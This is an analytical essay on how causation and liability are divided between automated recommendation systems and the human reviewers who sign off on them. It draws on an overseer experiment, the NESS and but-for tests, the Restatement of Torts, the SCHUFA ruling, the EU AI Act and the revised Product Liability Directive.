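The degree of blame does better because it depends on what people believe. Some of the actions on the last flight looked plausible, so a participant with several to choose from could reasonably think that another would have saved the drone, while a participant with only one had much less reason to think so. The questionnaire came after all ten flights, though, so the answers may also reflect the first nine, in which the system always left the correct action available.

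Participants with one action could only approve or reject it, like reviewers under required sign-off, but rejecting it would not have saved the drone. Participants in the whole experiment rejected everything in fewer than 2% of their decisions. Faas and colleagues call such an option a "pseudo-choice". A doctor has a real choice when nobody else can sign a denial she refuses, because her refusal gets the patient paid. The experiment is more relevant to a doctor who believes that a colleague will sign whatever she refuses. She is likely to feel less responsible, whether or not she is right about the colleague.

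The group with one action also made the best decisions, because the system had removed every wrong answer on the first nine flights. Leaving two or four actions did not significantly improve accuracy compared with leaving all six. The only design that made the drone safer in this experiment was therefore the one that made its overseers feel less responsible. If a real system with this design removed the correct action by mistake, the overseer would feel little responsibility and could not prevent the crash. In Douer and Meyer's laboratory study, participants' sense of their own contribution also rose and fell with their measured influence, but they could still overrule the system.

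### Should a definition match these judgments?

A measure can aim to describe how people judge or to improve on their judgments. Carro and Lagnado say their approach is descriptive. They think it matters to the law because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. A lawyer who wants to predict how jurors will see a reviewer would probably learn more from these experiments than from 1/(k + 1). If a formula is offered to predict people's judgments, every mismatch with those judgments counts against it.

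If a formula is meant to correct people's judgments, we should perhaps expect its results to differ from them. Participants gave Henry a causal rating of 93 for deciding to hack the bank and gave the AI 80 for the same decision. A formula that treats the two alike may correct a bias, or it may miss something important, such as the fact that people expect a human to know better. We can't determine which from the ratings, because the disagreement is about whether that expectation should affect causation, blame or neither.

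The two aims are harder to separate in practice, because people who propose definitions of causation often appeal to ordinary judgments. Halpern supports his modified definition partly by how well it handles familiar examples, and he and Hitchcock used Knobe and Fraser's experiment on the missing pens to illustrate their account of normality. If it is a mark against a definition that it implies the antidote saved the coffee drinker when most people would deny this, then a survey of what people say should also count as evidence, and for more than a philosopher's guess.

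A defender of the formal definitions could answer that a person's judgment tests a definition only if the person accepts the model the definition is applied to and answers a question about causation alone. The bank experiments meet neither condition. The story says that Henry's request triggered the hack, yet participants on average rated the likelihood of the loss without him at 41 out of 100, so many of them must have used a different model. Their causal ratings also rose and fell with their blame ratings, which suggests that some of them took "cause" to mean "fault". A better test would ask each participant which changes would have prevented the harm, calculate a degree of responsibility from those answers, and compare it with the same person's causal rating.

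Researchers sometimes appeal to intuition only when it supports them. Qi and colleagues use it against the Shapley value but set it aside when it counts against their own rule. Faas and colleagues say their findings support the view that responsibility requires a meaningful choice, because participants without one felt less responsible. But those same participants held the AI system as responsible as its developer, and here the researchers side with philosophers who deny that machines are moral agents, and recommend designing oversight to discourage people from thinking they are. They may be right on both points, but they are using the philosophical theory to decide which of the participants' answers to accept, so those answers can't be an independent test of the theory.

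## How the law divides fault among sufficient causes

A patient who sues over a harmful denial has to show that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the harm. Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, generally treats causation as a yes-or-no question. Courts divide the damages only among parties whose conduct was a cause, and they consider factors that the formula 1/(k + 1) leaves out, such as how careless each party was.

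### Proving a cause

American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding unless a court adopts it. A draft of the third edition, *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005), explains that the but-for test settles most questions of causation. Under this test, the injured person must prove that, more likely than not, the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct.

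This standard turns probabilities into all-or-nothing results. In cases about toxic substances, courts generally let a jury find causation if exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, because the exposure then more likely than not caused a particular patient's illness. We can apply the same reasoning to automated recommendations. Suppose doctors working alone wrongly deny 1% of claims, and doctors using a program wrongly deny 3%. If the program adds errors without preventing any, it caused two thirds of the wrongful denials, so each patient could meet the standard. If the rate with the program were 1.5%, it would have caused only one third, and no patient could meet the standard without further evidence about her own file. According to the draft, such calculations require reliable studies and a patient who resembles the people studied.

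The defendants have to disprove causation instead if a patient sues several parties who each wrongly put her at risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, but can't reasonably be expected to prove which. This could happen if a hospital used two defective diagnostic systems and kept no record of which one recommended the wrong treatment. This isn't overdetermination, because possibly only one system contributed to the harm.

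### Two fires

In the standard legal example of overdetermination, a railway's fire merges with another fire and burns down a property that either fire alone would have destroyed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) explains that the case behind this example, *Anderson*, has long stood for the rule that someone can be liable for one of several sufficient causes. Lawyers sometimes justified the result by calling the railway's fire a "substantial factor", which caused confusion with toxic exposure cases where the phrase had a different role.

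The third Restatement dropped the substantial-factor test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons persuasive and adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Section 27 makes an exception for cases like the two fires. If each of several acts alone would have caused the physical harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Sebok (2024) describes this as firmly siding with *Anderson*. So when the program's mark and a doctor's independent denial are each sufficient, neither the developer nor the doctor can dispute causation by pointing to the other.

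Section 27 doesn't literally cover people whose acts are sufficient only in combination. Lando and Schweizer give an example in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, where three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient. The same would be true of each reviewer's mark if a program, a nurse and a doctor all marked an insurance claim, and the insurer denied any claim with at least two marks. Lando and Schweizer note that the Restatement suggests using the NESS test for such cases.

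The section is also limited to physical harm. It could apply to a patient whose illness got worse because an insurer refused treatment, but not to van Terheyden's $350 bill, which is a financial loss.

### The NESS test and its rival

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré first described the NESS test, and Richard Wright developed it in detail from 1985. As Halpern states it, an event A is a cause of B if A belongs to a set of actual events that is sufficient for B but would not be sufficient without A. Wright wrote about the law, but Braham and van Hees used the test in their theory of moral responsibility.

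In the dry forest example, the test agrees with Halpern and Pearl's original and updated definitions that the lightning and the match are both causes of the fire. The lightning was sufficient for the fire by itself, and the empty set left after removing it was not. The same is true of the match.

The two approaches seem to give different results in a case of preemption. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, the shot caused her death and the poison did not, for the same reason that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. But the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning passes the NESS test.

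Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact matters but doesn't see how the test can take it into account. If Pamela drinks poisoned tea, she dies whether or not something else kills her first, so the poisoning and the drinking are sufficient for her death without the condition that she was alive when the poison took effect. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, and whether it must include the fact that Pamela wasn't immune to the poison or that nobody gave her an antidote.

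The disagreement arises because Halpern and Wright use "sufficient" differently. Halpern takes it to mean that the events guarantee the outcome. Wright requires every condition of a causal law to be met, including the steps by which poison kills. Pamela died too early for all of these conditions to be met, so on Wright's reading the two approaches agree about her. Halpern objects that Wright never defines a causal law or says which laws are relevant, and argues that a precise version of the test would need something like structural equations.

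Halpern also asks whether the set can include things that didn't happen. If it can, a reviewer's failure to use her veto is a cause, but so is the failure of 99 other employees who could have stopped the denial. Courts usually handle this by asking who had a duty to act, because a person is generally not liable for failing to act without one. This singles out the reviewer without changing the definition of a cause.

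### Copied and replaceable signatures

Suppose either the program's mark or a doctor's approval is enough for a denial, and the doctor copies the program. Her approval is sufficient by itself, so it is a cause under the NESS test, as it is under the original definition. Under the modified definition, her degree of responsibility is 0 in the simplest model because the recommendation determines her choice. Copying the program doesn't change the NESS result, because the test doesn't depend on why an event happened.

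Section 27 is less clear about the doctor. Her approval counts as a cause if it would have caused the harm without the other act, the program's recommendation, but without that recommendation she would not have approved the denial. She is a cause if we remove only the recommendation and hold her approval fixed, but not if we let her approval disappear with it. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the second would reward doctors for approving recommendations without thinking.

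Section 27 covers "multiple acts", so it does not apply to the doctor with a colleague in reserve, because only she signed. Her approval also fails the but-for test, but it is a NESS cause, as it was when we applied Braham and van Hees's theory to her.

Whether the colleague's readiness to sign is also a NESS cause depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means enough to guarantee the outcome, the readiness is a cause, like the poison in the tea. On Wright's reading the readiness is not a cause, because the colleague would have signed only if the first doctor had refused, and the first doctor never refused.

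| Arrangement | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| Required sign-off | System and reviewer | System and reviewer |
| Veto window, no veto | System and reviewer | System and reviewer, if omissions count |
| Two independent routes | None | System and reviewer |
| Reviewer copies the system | System | System and reviewer |
| Second reviewer in reserve | System | System and first reviewer; on Halpern's reading, also the second |

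The reviewer who signed or failed to veto is therefore a NESS cause in every row, so she meets the threshold even if the harm would have happened anyway. A court that used only the but-for test and section 27 could still clear the doctor who had a colleague in reserve, unless it defined the harm more narrowly, for example as the denial on the day she signed.

### From causes to percentages

Deciding whether two parties caused a harm is separate from deciding what each should pay. Sebok explains in *Damages* that section 27 leaves the second question to a later part of the Restatement, which makes both parties liable for all or part of the damages when two wrongful causes take effect simultaneously.

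If the parties are jointly and severally liable, the patient can collect the full damages from either of them, but only once. Two parties with degree 1 therefore don't owe her twice her loss, as their degrees might suggest. But two parties with degree 1/2 can also each be liable for the full damages, so a lower degree doesn't necessarily reduce what a defendant owes the patient.

Most American states use some form of comparative fault, in which a jury assigns percentages of fault that add up to 100. The main factors listed in the Restatement's volume on apportionment are the nature of each party's conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

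A degree of responsibility could help a jury with the second factor, the strength of the causal connection. When the reviewer copies the system, the system's degree is 1 and the reviewer's is 1/2 or 0, which supports giving the developer a larger percentage of the fault. When the reviewer's sign-off is required, both have degree 1, so the degrees give no reason to favour either party. Lawyers also use "strength of the causal connection" to mean how direct or foreseeable the harm was, which the degree doesn't measure.

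The percentages of fault that a jury assigns can differ from the parties' causal shares. In a verdict against Tesla in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a driver who had taken his eyes off the road while using the company's Autopilot software, and 33% to Tesla. If either careful driving or a better system would have prevented the crash, each party has degree 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. The two-to-one split presumably reflects how the jury viewed each party's conduct.

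Unlike that driver, who was a private motorist, a doctor or loan officer usually has an employer, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The company that set a hurried reviewer's pace may therefore have to pay for her share of the fault, even if hers is the larger share.

### When a score is already a decision

The best-known European ruling on people who follow automated recommendations concerns data protection. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After it passed on negative information about a woman identified as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

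Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If the lender's decision had been the only one, a loan officer's involvement might have put OQ's case outside the article. But the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

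The CJEU was concerned that treating SCHUFA's score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

This test depends more on how the loan officer usually decides than on her power to change the outcome. If the bank would have lent the money had she approved the loan, her refusal is a but-for cause with degree 1, however closely she follows the score. "Draws strongly" is closer to what the ResQu score measures, which is how predictable her decisions are from the recommendation. The ruling shifts attention from the person who formally decides to the company that produces the score. It doesn't clear the lender, and the same argument could apply to a vendor whose recommendations an insurer's doctors almost always follow.

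Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid authorisation. The judgment does not divide damages or interpret the GDPR's separate article on compensation.

### Oversight duties and a withdrawn directive

Lawyers often read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human somewhere in the decision process. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires something different. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override an output or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most credit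 scoring systems are classed as high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resulting package delayed a core part of the Act and that some of the Act's rules were still not in force in October 2026. The Act's oversight duties don't set anyone's share of damages, but they could help a court judge whether an employer gave its reviewers a realistic chance to intervene.

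The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. The Socialist member Brando Benifei also discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

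Reviving the old text would do little to help a patient whose claim a doctor denied on a program's advice. Its preamble excluded harm that resulted from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace to a human act than it would be without AI. The denial is indeed no harder to trace to the doctor who signed it, but the patient might still struggle to prove what the developer contributed, especially if the doctor says she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

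### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides a more direct way to hold the developer liable. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof of negligence, and products now include software. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), a company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so building a program in-house doesn't by itself exempt the company.

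The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. It must also presume the link if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The defect itself can be presumed if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage.

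The defendant can rebut these presumptions. If a developer proves that the doctor would have made the same mistake without its system, that would disprove causation under a strict but-for test but not under a rule like section 27. The directive doesn't define a causal link, so courts will have to choose between these approaches.

Once a defect in the system is established as a cause, the doctor's contribution doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. If the defect and a doctor's mistake together cause €10,000 of damage, the developer is liable for the full €10,000, whether the doctor's degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1. The developer may seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. The developer's liability to the patient can fall only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was also at fault.

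The directive also makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage. A company that pays can normally recover money from the others. But a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can't recover anything from that firm if the manufacturer has waived that right by contract. The manufacturer may therefore bear the whole loss even if the small firm's software caused it.

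These rules apply only to death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, and to financial losses that result from them. A patient whose health deteriorates after a wrongful denial might have a claim, but a refused loan or an unpaid $350 bill is not enough by itself.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this date one day earlier. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must also write the directive into national law, and Austria had only a ministerial draft in November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts differ, including on what evidence companies must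 disclose. Differences in disclosure rules could affect whether a patient can learn what happens to files that doctors refuse to sign.

### Choosing shares for their effects

Legislators can also divide liability according to how it will affect future behaviour. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) use a mathematical model in which a manufacturer chooses the accuracy and price of an AI system, and a user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. A mistake may harm a third party who cannot prevent it.

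If the user correctly estimates the system's accuracy, the best rule in this model makes her fully liable. Suppose each error costs her $1,000 in damages and a better version of the system would reduce the error rate from 2% to 1%. The better version would save her $10 per case on average, so she would pay up to $10 more per case for it. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to improve the system even though it pays no damages.

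This fails if she trusts the system so much that she thinks both versions almost never make mistakes, because she then won't pay extra for the better one. If the manufacturer were liable for half the damages, improving the system would save it $5 per case, whatever she believes. In some conditions, giving the manufacturer a larger share also leads the user to put more effort into her own judgement. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that both parties can afford to pay damages, which may not be true of an individual reviewer.

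The best shares in this model depend on what people believe and how they respond to costs, so two cases with identical structural equations can call for different shares. A legislator could give the developer a larger share because reviewers trust its system too much, even though each party's contribution was necessary for the harm. A degree of responsibility can't determine that choice, but the underlying causal model can help predict whether more careful reviewers would prevent any harm. If a colleague signs whatever a reviewer refuses, making the reviewer pay more will achieve little unless the colleague's incentives change too.
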